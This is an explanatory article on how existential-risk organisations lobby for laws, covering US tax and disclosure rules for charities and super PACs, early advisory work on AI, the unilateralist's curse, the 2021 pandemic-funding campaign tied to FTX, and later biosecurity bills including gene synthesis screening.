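# Lobbying for laws on catastrophic risk by existential-risk organisations

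## Existential-risk organisations and the rules on lobbying

Existential-risk organisations are research and advocacy groups whose stated purpose includes reducing the risk of human extinction or global catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that also covers events that would seriously harm civilisation worldwide but from which humanity might recover. Most of the early groups did academic research and advised governments. Since about 2020, a growing number have lobbied for particular laws, first on pandemics and then mainly on artificial intelligence. Some now also help finance election campaigns in the United States.

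The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's ranking of dangers explains much about which bills existential-risk organisations support. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. The legal scholar John Bliss cites these figures in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) but cautions that such estimates are highly speculative and could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

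University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, employ academics who publish and sometimes brief officials. Think tanks, such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, do policy research outside universities. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, campaigns for laws and funds research. PauseAI, a grassroots group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers to protest and write to legislators. Many of these organisations are supported by funders such as Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Much of the money and many of the staff come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. The movement overlaps heavily with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

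A research-driven group studies the risks first, compares the possible remedies, and uses the results to choose which laws to support, whereas a trade association starts from its members' interests. Bliss interviewed 53 people and observed one legal research group, the Legal Priorities Project, from the inside. He describes a "priorities methodology": formal procedures for choosing goals and strategies, meant to find the work with the largest effect and to limit cognitive bias. He also found that the method causes friction when the groups try to mobilise a broader movement. Groups are research-driven to different degrees; PauseAI, for example, began with a demand rather than with questions, as the Cambridge centre did.

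### One bill, six activities

Suppose a US senator introduces a bill on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. Under the bill, developers would have to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon before releasing it. An American charity that works on existential risk wants the bill to pass. It could do any of the following.

| Activity | What the charity does | Position under the tax rules for charities |
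|---|---|---|
| Research | Publishes a balanced study of how far current models help with weapon-making, and concludes that Congress should require tests | Not lobbying |
| Education | Runs a public course on AI and biology that leaves the bill out | Not lobbying |
| Expert advice | Answers a written request from a Senate committee for technical help with the testing clause | Not lobbying |
| Direct lobbying | Visits senators' staff to ask for a yes vote | Lobbying, within a spending limit |
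| Grassroots lobbying | Emails the public, asking people to call their senators about the bill | Lobbying, within a smaller limit |
| Election spending | Buys advertisements against a senator because she opposes the bill | Forbidden |

The definitions behind the first five rows come from a Treasury regulation, the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who may help to write the legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that meets the same two conditions and also encourages people to act. Encouragement includes urging people to contact a legislator, printing a senator's phone number or naming a senator as undecided. An email to 100,000 strangers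 that praises the bill without encouraging them to act is therefore not lobbying. However, some paid mass-media advertisements in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill can count as lobbying even without such encouragement.

"Specific legislation" includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet, so a charity that asks a senator to sponsor its own draft bill is lobbying.

Under the exception for research, a study may openly back a pending bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and does not directly urge them to act. In one of the regulation's examples, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, endorses a Senate bill to ban it and names the undecided senators on the committee, yet still falls within the exception. If the study also told readers to write to those senators, it would become grassroots lobbying. A "fact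 sheet" that reports only the experiments on one side does not qualify for the exception.

The exception for expert advice is much narrower. It applies only when a committee or another governmental body requests the advice in writing. If a single senator's aide emails a question, a reply that supports the bill is direct lobbying unless it qualifies as research. The same applies to testimony that the charity submits to a committee on its own initiative.

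The largest gap for AI policy may be the executive branch. The regulation limits "legislation" to the work of Congress, state legislatures, local councils and similar bodies, plus ballot measures. If the imagined bill passed and a federal agency had to write the testing rules, the charity could send the agency a complete draft without any of that work counting as lobbying for tax purposes. Asking the White House for an executive order would not count either.

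### What a charity may spend

US charities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. By default, they may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities, a test with no fixed numerical threshold. Congress was uneasy about that test and enacted an alternative in 1976, according to a Treasury explanation in Tax Notes. Under section 501(h), a charity can file a short form and accept a dollar limit instead. Churches and private foundations cannot use this option.

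The limit depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what it spends on its mission in a year. The tax agency's own page, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, gives the rates: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million a year the sum is:

- 20% of $500,000 = $100,000
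- 15% of $500,000 = $75,000
- 10% of $500,000 = $50,000
- 5% of $500,000 = $25,000

The charity's total lobbying allowance is $250,000. It may spend up to a quarter of this, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). A charity that never appeals to the public can spend the whole allowance on direct lobbying.

The formula lets smaller charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. A charity with a $500,000 budget may spend a fifth of it, and the $2 million charity an eighth. The limit reaches its $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million, so a charity that spends $50 million may use only 2% of its budget for lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit in a year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

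The test measures spending, so unpaid work does not count towards it. If volunteers go door to door with a petition for the bill, the charity can leave out their hours but must count what it pays to recruit and train them and to print the petitions. This suits groups whose main resource is volunteers.

The cost of research can later count as lobbying. In another of the regulation's examples, an organisation spends $5,000 on a balanced report meant mainly for a lobbying campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The cost of the report itself then counts as grassroots lobbying. If the organisation had first sent the report, without the letter, to universities and newspapers on the scale usual for such work, only the later mailing would count. A think tank that routinely publishes its research widely is therefore mostly safe from having the cost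 of that research counted as lobbying.

### Action funds, super PACs and foundations

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its allowance usually sets up a second organisation under section 501(c)(4), which covers social-welfare groups, and often gives it a name ending in "Action Fund". The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has one. According to the IRS, such a group may make lobbying its primary activity without endangering its tax exemption. The charity needs to set up the group in advance, because an organisation that loses 501(c)(3) status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4). Donors get no charitable tax deduction for gifts to the 501(c)(4), so the charity keeps the research and the second organisation does the lobbying.

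Election rules are the other reason for the split between charities and 501(c)(4)s. Under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, a charity may not support or oppose any candidate, directly or indirectly. It may hold a public forum where all the candidates discuss AI, as long as the event favours none of them. A 501(c)(4) may do some campaign work if that is not its primary activity.

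Larger sums can go to a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend without limit to elect or defeat candidates. Permitted donors include individuals, companies and unions, but not foreign nationals, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed the limits on spending that political parties coordinate with their candidates, but Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties* notes that the restrictions on super PACs remain.

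Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) generally keeps its donors private, except for some who give specifically for election advertising. So when a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public may learn the nonprofit's name but not who supplied the money, and this lack of disclosure draws criticism.

Private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, face the tightest rules. They pay a tax on any grant earmarked for lobbying, meaning that the foundation and recipient have agreed, orally or in writing, to use the money that way. But according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation owes no tax on a general support grant to a charity, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying.

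A foundation can fund a project that includes lobbying without owing tax if its grant is no larger than the non-lobbying part of the budget. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation can give up to $180,000 untaxed, but if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $100,000 each, covering the whole project including the lobbying, and owe no tax.

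This flexibility does not extend to action funds. When a foundation gives to a group that is not a public charity, the grant agreement must expressly prohibit lobbying, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations*. Action funds must therefore raise their lobbying money elsewhere, mainly from individuals. The rule has a strong effect on existential-risk organisations because their field depends on a few very rich donors.

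### What federal disclosure shows

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes part of this work public. It is separate from the tax rules and applies different tests. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person is a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period. An organisation with its own staff lobbyists must register if it also spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a client. Britain and the European Union have their own registers, with different definitions.

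Registered organisations file quarterly reports that list their lobbyists, the general issues they lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they approached, and the amount they spent, rounded to the nearest $10,000. They file a separate report on political contributions twice a year. A quarterly report can show that a group lobbied the Senate on AI, but it does not have to name the senators.

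The 20% rule alone can exempt a group that lobbies a lot from registering. If ten researchers at an institute each spend 15% of their time lobbying congressional staff for the imagined AI bill, they do the work of one and a half full-time lobbyists. Yet none of them meets the definition of a lobbyist, so the institute need not register, whatever it spends. Testimony before a committee does not count towards the 20%, as Alliance for Justice notes in its *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), although the tax rules can class the same testimony as direct lobbying. Research counts only if the researchers intended it, when they did it, for use in lobbying contacts. Once a group registers, it must include the time of every employee who helped, whether or not they are lobbyists.

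The Act's definition of lobbying excludes grassroots and state lobbying. In the guidance's example, a company plans a campaign for a new road and pays for advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company reports the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees. Charities may instead report the figures they calculate for the tax agency, which must include grassroots and state lobbying. Two groups with identical programmes can therefore report quite different totals.

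Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks the filings every year. From a sample of 101 quarterly reports, GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. The audit's legal mandate does not include finding groups that should have registered but did not, or checking whether the filings cover all the lobbying that took place.

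Invented figures for the $2 million charity show how much spending a federal lobbying report can leave out. In one year the charity spends $300,000 on a balanced study not written for use in lobbying meetings, $80,000 on the public course, $60,000 on lobbying congressional offices, $40,000 on emails asking voters to call their senators, and $50,000 on lobbying for a twin bill in California. This legal spending totals $530,000. Calling it all lobbying would be unfair, since more than half paid for research. But a federal report would show $60,000 under the Act's own definitions and $150,000 under the tax definitions. If the charity spread its lobbying of Congress evenly over the year, it would spend $15,000 a quarter, which is below the threshold, and would not have to file anything.

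## Before 2020: advising governments and the reasons for not lobbying

Before 2020, most existential-risk organisations advised governments and rarely asked for a particular law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from what became the Oxford Martin School. The school pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and it supported policy outreach. Sandberg (2024), who worked at the institute, describes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* an ethos of telling policymakers, entrepreneurs and the public about neglected problems, then handing each topic to others once it had matured. He recalls that in its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. An institute of that size had few people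 to spare for lobbying.

Some of the clearest records of this advice come from Britain. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute sent joint written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its 2016 inquiry into robotics and AI. Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, made a separate submission in a personal capacity, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute gave oral evidence that May (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2016).

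A year later, people from the same circle gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, drew on colleagues at the Cambridge centre and began with the benefits of AI, arguing that their distribution mattered as well as their size. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists Bostrom as a witness. He did not go into the risks there, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, although his institute's written evidence was explicit about them and offered help with policy. He also spoke at a 2017 meeting of the British parliamentary group for future generations, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Britain had no bill on advanced AI at the time that the advisers could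 ask members to vote for.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. In 2017 Baum counted 45 projects in 30 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. A government would need such a list to regulate the projects.

### Open letters, a weapons campaign and a resolution

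The Future of Life Institute worked more publicly. Its open letter of January 2015 called for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, but made no requests of legislators. A second letter that July called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The institute followed it with *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about swarms of small drones that kill many people, and a 2018 pledge not to help make or use such weapons. Governments were already discussing these weapons under a UN convention, so the campaigners had a forum and could seek a familiar remedy, a treaty. By the end of 2019, however, the convention's members had agreed only on 11 non-binding guiding principles.

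The institute had more success in California, where it asked for much less. In January 2017 it had gathered researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, where they produced 23 principles for AI development. In April 2018 Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution endorsing the principles, and it passed the state senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), which lists 73 sponsors. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) describes the resolution as legislation that the state adopted unanimously. US tax rules treat a resolution as legislation, so asking a legislator to vote for this one would have been direct lobbying.

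The resolution had no legal effect, however. The California Legislature's *Assembly Concurrent Resolution No. 215* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" and imposes no duty on any developer. Kiley told Techwire that he was using it to begin a dialogue with legislators and draw their attention to the issues. That was a modest aim, and unanimity is easy to get for a measure that binds nobody. When a nearly identical resolution came up more than six years later, analysts at the California State Assembly found the principles as relevant as in 2017. Few rules that required anyone to do something specific about AI would have stayed relevant for so long.

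### How the advocates saw their work

Bliss spent three years on the study that became *Existential Advocacy*. He interviewed people who worked full-time at a total of 18 organisations, and sat in on 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project over five months in 2021 and 2022. The study therefore describes the years just after the period covered here, plus what people remembered of earlier years. Bliss came to take part in the group's strategy discussions and broadly shares its concerns. He acknowledges that this rapport probably influenced some of his interpretations.

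Some interviewees told Bliss that lawyers in effective altruism had until recently thought law "useless" for the movement's causes. Law students were told to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. Bliss mostly met people who had since decided that law was worth their time, so he may understate how common the older view was.

The interviewees also doubted that politicians would listen. One guessed that 99.5% of policymakers did not seriously believe humans could go extinct within a century. Another said lawmakers asked how they could think about the subject with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Many feared that appealing to the public instead, or "going broad", would politicise the issue and weaken their careful way of choosing priorities. Most disliked the approach of the film *Slaughterbots*, because strong emotions might pull the movement towards nearer and smaller dangers.

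Many saw future generations as their main constituency, but some refused to say that they "represented" people who could never give them instructions. One thought it almost irresponsible to follow the wishes of people alive today, given how badly humans judge unlikely risks. Most still felt answerable to the living too.

Their working habits also slowed them down. Confident claims help in lobbying, but colleagues distrusted anyone who sounded too certain. Some interviewees admitted to speaking "a different dialect" with officials. Before commenting on a planned UN declaration on future generations, the Legal Priorities Project debated at length whether its comments would change anything and what else its staff could do with the time.

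### The case for waiting

One argument against lobbying was that it was too early to write good laws. A safety law has to define which systems it covers and what their makers must do, and in the mid-2010s nobody knew what a dangerous AI system would look like. Researchers would learn more as the technology developed, so legislators who waited would write better rules, provided the knowledge came before the danger.

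Several experts at the 2016 Commons inquiry held similar views. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre, warned against too much red tape "at the wrong time". The computer scientist Nick Jennings said that nobody in the room would have to worry about a machine takeover in their lifetime. Philip Nelson, who chaired Britain's research councils, wanted officials to start thinking about oversight of driverless cars straight away, even if the rules came later. The argument depends most on the assumption that people will learn what they need to know before the danger arrives. Bostrom had rejected that assumption in 2002. In a passage that Bliss quotes, he argued that people have to act on foresight because an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from the mistake.

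Early rules might also be hard to correct. If the first AI law defines its subject badly, companies organise their compliance around the definition, an agency hires staff to enforce it, and legislators move on to other subjects. Anyone who wants a better law must then overcome all of that, and may wish there had been no law at all. But laws passed late become hard to change in the same way, so this is a better argument for expiry dates and scheduled reviews than for not lobbying.

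The danger of publicity applies mainly to biology. Campaigners have to convince legislators that a threat is real, and specific evidence convinces best. But legislatures mostly work in public, and a specific account of how to start a pandemic could help someone start one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mentions a precedent for such caution. After two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. This danger restricts what campaigners can say more than whether they can campaign, since a group can ask Congress to require gene synthesis screening (checks on orders for custom DNA) without describing any pathogen.

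### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues are mainly concerned with a problem that arises even among careful, well-meaning people. For example, several groups might each be able to launch a loud public campaign for an AI law, and one campaign is enough to make the issue public, and perhaps partisan, for all of them. Each group estimates whether a campaign would do good, and acts if its estimate is positive. A harmful campaign therefore goes ahead if even one group wrongly expects it to do good.

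In their model, each group's estimate equals the true value of the campaign plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value is −1, a harm about as large as a typical error, a group misjudges the campaign as good only when its error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 0.159. The chance that all *N* groups hold back is then 0.841^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^*N*.

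| Groups able to act | Chance that the harmful campaign happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

A group can correct for this by recognising that if it is the only one in favour, it has probably made the largest error. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the value of such projects averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, each of four groups should act only when its estimate exceeds 1. That rule cuts the chance of the harmful campaign from 50% to about 9%. If the campaign were really worth +1, at least one group would still launch it about 94% of the time, so in this example the rule would rarely prevent a beneficial campaign.

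Groups can also pool their evidence, follow existing rules or hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone until the bias disappears. They cite the American microbiologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference, also at Asilomar, could agree on guidelines. The reasoning also counts against lone vetoes, because if every member of a coalition must approve a bill, the most pessimistic member can block a good one.

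The model fits publicity better than lawmaking. One rash group can tie an issue to a political party, and the others may be unable to undo that, but a group cannot pass a law without persuading a legislature. The errors of existential-risk organisations were also not independent, since the groups shared funders, staff and reading. If they all made exactly the same error, ten groups would be no more likely to act than one, and a vote among them would not catch the mistake.

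Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a problem for every decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their principle makes things worse wherever people are already too reluctant to act alone. Judging by the attitudes Bliss recorded, people in this movement could well have been too reluctant.

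### The case for starting early

Legislation is slow, so a group that waits until it knows exactly which rule it wants may get that rule years too late. The Commons inquiry, which could not itself change the law, lasted from March 2016 to May 2017. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the Act came into force in August 2024, and many of its duties applied later.

Waiting also makes it more likely that legislators will write the rules in a crisis. Bliss cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people neglect rare dangers until a recent event makes them vivid, and then overreact. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever proposals are available, so a carefully prepared draft could be very valuable then.

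Staying silent may not even delay a law. If legislators are going to act anyway, a research group that stays out leaves the drafting to companies and other interests. This weakens both the argument from ignorance and the argument that rules are hard to correct, but only where a law is coming. The Legal Priorities Project tried to judge this case by case, telling staff in an internal report to consider how likely a legislature or government was to take up an issue without them.

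All of this is a stronger argument for preparation than for lobbying. A group could spend years drafting bills and getting to know officials before asking anyone for a vote.

### What had changed by 2020

After COVID-19 emerged, campaigners no longer had to convince legislators that a pandemic could happen, and experts had concrete measures to propose. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2020 proposal by Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis for a British national institute for biological security. Publicising particular pathogens remained as dangerous as before.

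For AI, secrecy had become pointless because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and the open letters had drawn wide attention. Bad laws were no easier to repeal than in 2015. The unilateralist's curse had, if anything, grown stronger because more groups could now act alone, although shared funders gave them a way to coordinate.

Interest in law was also growing within the movement. Students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded the Legal Priorities Project in 2020. Its staff initially focused on engineered pandemics, where they thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratories might help. They considered AI just as important but thought lawyers could do less about it.

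## Pandemic prevention: the campaign for $30 billion and later biosecurity bills

Guarding Against Pandemics, founded in 2020, was probably the first well-funded attempt by people in effective altruism to win specific spending from Congress. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former trader and congressional aide, ran it. His brother Sam funded it from the fortune he had made with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Harris, who reported on the campaign for *The American Prospect* in 2021, wrote that Gabe described philanthropy as a trader would, as a search for good bets that other people had missed. Gabe wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For COVID-19, that would have meant a vaccine by about May 2020.

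The group's big chance came at the end of March 2021, when President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years to protect Americans from future pandemics. According to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness*, the money would have improved the production of vaccines and treatments, trained people to respond to epidemics and built up the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. It would also have paid for work on universal vaccines against the pathogens most likely to cause pandemics, such as influenza, and on drugs that work against many viruses. When COVID-19 arrived, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was spending only about $500 million a year on emerging diseases.

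One estimate at the time put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at more than $16 trillion. The $30 billion programme would have cost about 0.19% of that, so it would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of another equally costly pandemic by about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could have measured so small a change in risk, before or after, so legislators had to trust that the programme would reduce the risk enough.

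### From $30 billion to nothing

Democrats planned to put the money into a $3.5 trillion budget bill and pass it by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. They held half the seats, so they could not lose a single senator. Joe Manchin of West Virginia rejected the total, and Democrats then had to choose which items to keep in a smaller bill.

By the start of August 2021, Democrats in Congress were reportedly considering cutting preparedness funding to $5 billion. In September the White House published a larger plan costing $65.3 billion, but its science adviser, Eric Lander, said it would ask Congress for only about $15 billion as a down payment. This was half the administration's earlier request, and negotiations were still under way. The much smaller bill that became law in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, left out the preparedness fund.

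Guarding Against Pandemics spent a six-figure sum on advertisements for the full $30 billion, and another on advertisements in key states during a congressional recess. It also hired outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists 13 people who worked on one lobbying contract. Twelve of them had worked in Congress, some for Democrats and some for Republicans. One had advised Nancy Pelosi, and another had been chief of staff of the House Republican Conference.

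The filings for that contract list six bills. Five are the budget bill, three ordinary spending bills and the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a package of public health reforms. The sixth is the Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act, a Republican proposal about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The filings don't give the group's position on any of the bills, so they don't show whether it supported the moratorium, opposed it or only wanted changes.

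### Did the money fail because no voters demanded it?

People who took part in the negotiations blamed a lack of public demand. Gabe Bankman-Fried later said that Democratic leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three priorities in the bill, and that hardly any had named pandemic preparedness. A former senior official in the Biden administration reportedly said in private that the White House could not fight effectively for money that members' constituents were not asking for. Both accounts are second-hand, and they suit the people who gave them because they put the blame on voters.

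Public support for the $30 billion may have been broad but weak. Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, found that 71% of voters, including 60% of Republicans, wanted Congress to provide the money, but respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. In November 2021, Denver voters rejected a ballot measure that would have raised taxes on cannabis to pay for pandemic research, which Guarding Against Pandemics had helped to fund. That result is consistent with weak support, though one local vote on one tax is thin evidence about the whole country.

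Politicians also worry more about organised groups that can punish them than about public opinion. The journalist Eric Levitz, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that the victims of the next pandemic cannot organise because they cannot know who they are. By contrast, if Democrats dropped new dental benefits for older people, the lobby group AARP would protest at once. This helps explain why preparedness was among the first cuts, but it explains the final result less well, because the dental benefits and paid family leave were also dropped from the bill. With so little money left, even a large popular campaign might have failed.

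The proposal had other supporters. The National Association of County and City Health Officials was lobbying offices across Congress for the full $30 billion, and Representative Ritchie Torres organised a letter of support that twenty Democrats signed. But Congress had already provided $10 billion for future pandemics in its COVID-19 relief law that March, which may have made it seem that the problem had been dealt with.

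The lack of public demand was partly the campaign's own choice. Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris that few people had built a political identity around pandemic preparedness, and he saw this as an advantage. He feared gridlock if the issue became partisan, and wanted disease containment to become a dull line in the budget. Many of the people Bliss interviewed also feared appealing to the public. A quiet approach can work for a small item in a growing budget, but it gave leaders no reason to protect pandemic funding once they had to choose what to cut.

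### The nonprofit, its PAC and the super PAC

The Bankman-Frieds ran their political work through several organisations because each could legally do something the others could not. Guarding Against Pandemics, as a 501(c)(4), did the lobbying and bought the advertisements about legislation.

It also set up a traditional political action committee (PAC), which may give money directly to candidates. Federal law limits each person's gifts to such a committee to $5,000 a year, so Sam's fortune was of little use. To raise $1 million in a year, the PAC needed at least 200 donors. The group therefore appealed to ordinary members of the effective altruism movement, arguing that small gifts were unusually valuable and that supporting candidates was a good way to build lasting relationships with both parties. Local group organisers funded by a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity,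 were not to promote the PAC during working hours.

The large sums went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that began spending in early 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried gave it about $27 million. It mostly backed candidates in Democratic primaries who, it said, would champion pandemic prevention. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it, so the same money can reach a larger share of the voters who decide the seat.

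Protect Our Future spent the most on Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had never held elected office. It spent more than $10 million supporting him in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth district, a huge sum for an unknown House candidate. House Majority PAC, which is close to the party's leaders in Congress, added nearly $1 million.

The money soon became the main issue in the race. Rivals accused Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, of trying to buy the seat, and several jointly protested against House Majority PAC's involvement. Bankman-Fried was also lobbying Washington on cryptocurrency regulation, so voters had some reason to doubt that he cared only about pandemics. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won on 17 May 2022 with about 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18%.

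Flynn might have done worse without the advertisements, so his defeat does not prove that they had no effect. Other candidates that Protect Our Future supported did win, but many were already favourites, so their victories are equally weak evidence of what the money achieved. Salinas later sponsored a bill on gene synthesis screening, which the House passed in 2026. In her speech on the bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), she praised Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer in her district. The super PAC had spent $10 million to keep her out of Congress, yet she became an ally, and a local employer may have given her a better reason to take up the subject than any donor could.

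### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main funder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the super PAC he had also financed lost its money at the same time. Gabe Bankman-Fried, the nonprofit's director, left that month. The team that ran the FTX Future Fund, Sam's fund for projects to improve the long-term future, had resigned the day before the bankruptcy. Groups that had been counting on its grants had to look elsewhere, and some worried that FTX's creditors would demand back money they had already received.

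FTX's new managers asked politicians to return its donations, and many politicians gave the money to charity. In 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he later received a 25-year sentence. Prosecutors said he had used customers' deposits to fund more than $100 million in political donations. Biosecurity advocates had lost a rich donor, and those with ties to effective altruism now had to explain those ties to the offices they visited. The scandal badly damaged the advocates' finances and reputation, but the bills had other sponsors.

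### Preparedness laws after the campaign

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act six weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, as part of the year-end spending law. The act created a White House office for pandemic policy and made the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention subject to Senate confirmation. It also authorised help with student loans for public health workers who serve in areas with staff shortages (American Society for Microbiology, *ASM Responds to RFI on PAHPA Reauthorization*, 2026). That month Congress also passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers a wider range of disasters.

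Guarding Against Pandemics had lobbied on the PREVENT Pandemics Act, but its influence is hard to see. The sponsor, Senator Patty Murray, chaired the health committee and was already pressing for public health reform. By the time the bill passed, the group had collapsed. The act was also far smaller than the $30 billion proposal. Much of it authorised agencies to run programmes, but Congress still had to appropriate the money separately.

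The older Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, first passed in 2006, has fared worse. It underpins the national stockpile, federal emergency support for hospitals and local health departments, and the development of vaccines and drugs against specific threats. Congress is supposed to renew it every few years, but its core authorities expired in 2023, and a Senate bill introduced that year to renew them failed. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) announced a new attempt on 24 November 2026, sponsored by Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican doctor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so they will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again.

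Before drafting the bill, the two members asked outside groups for suggestions. The American Society for Microbiology sent a long list, which included $120 million a year to monitor wastewater for disease, a revived advisory council on antibiotic resistance and new incentives to develop antibiotics. The society has more than 38,000 members and a staff for federal affairs. Existential-risk organisations are a small minority of the groups involved in a bill like this one, alongside scientific societies, health departments and companies, most of which became involved earlier.

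### How gene synthesis screening works

Researchers can order custom DNA online and receive it within days. They send a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and the company makes the molecule. Screening is meant to stop someone from ordering the genes of a dangerous virus in this way. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the process from the point of view of a DNA company's head:

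1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use.
3. The company makes the DNA or turns the order down.

How well screening works depends heavily on the shortest sequence the company checks. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the 2024 federal framework started with sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. That minimum was due to drop to 50 in October 2026, when the framework would also require ways to detect several short, harmless-looking orders that could be combined into something dangerous. A lower minimum makes it harder to order a dangerous gene in pieces without being noticed, but it gives the company many more sequences to check.

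Comparison with known threats has a second weakness. AI design tools can change a sequence so that it no longer resembles the natural one but may still do the same harm. Gammack concludes that screening must become both compulsory and technically better, because a law requiring only today's methods would leave this gap open.

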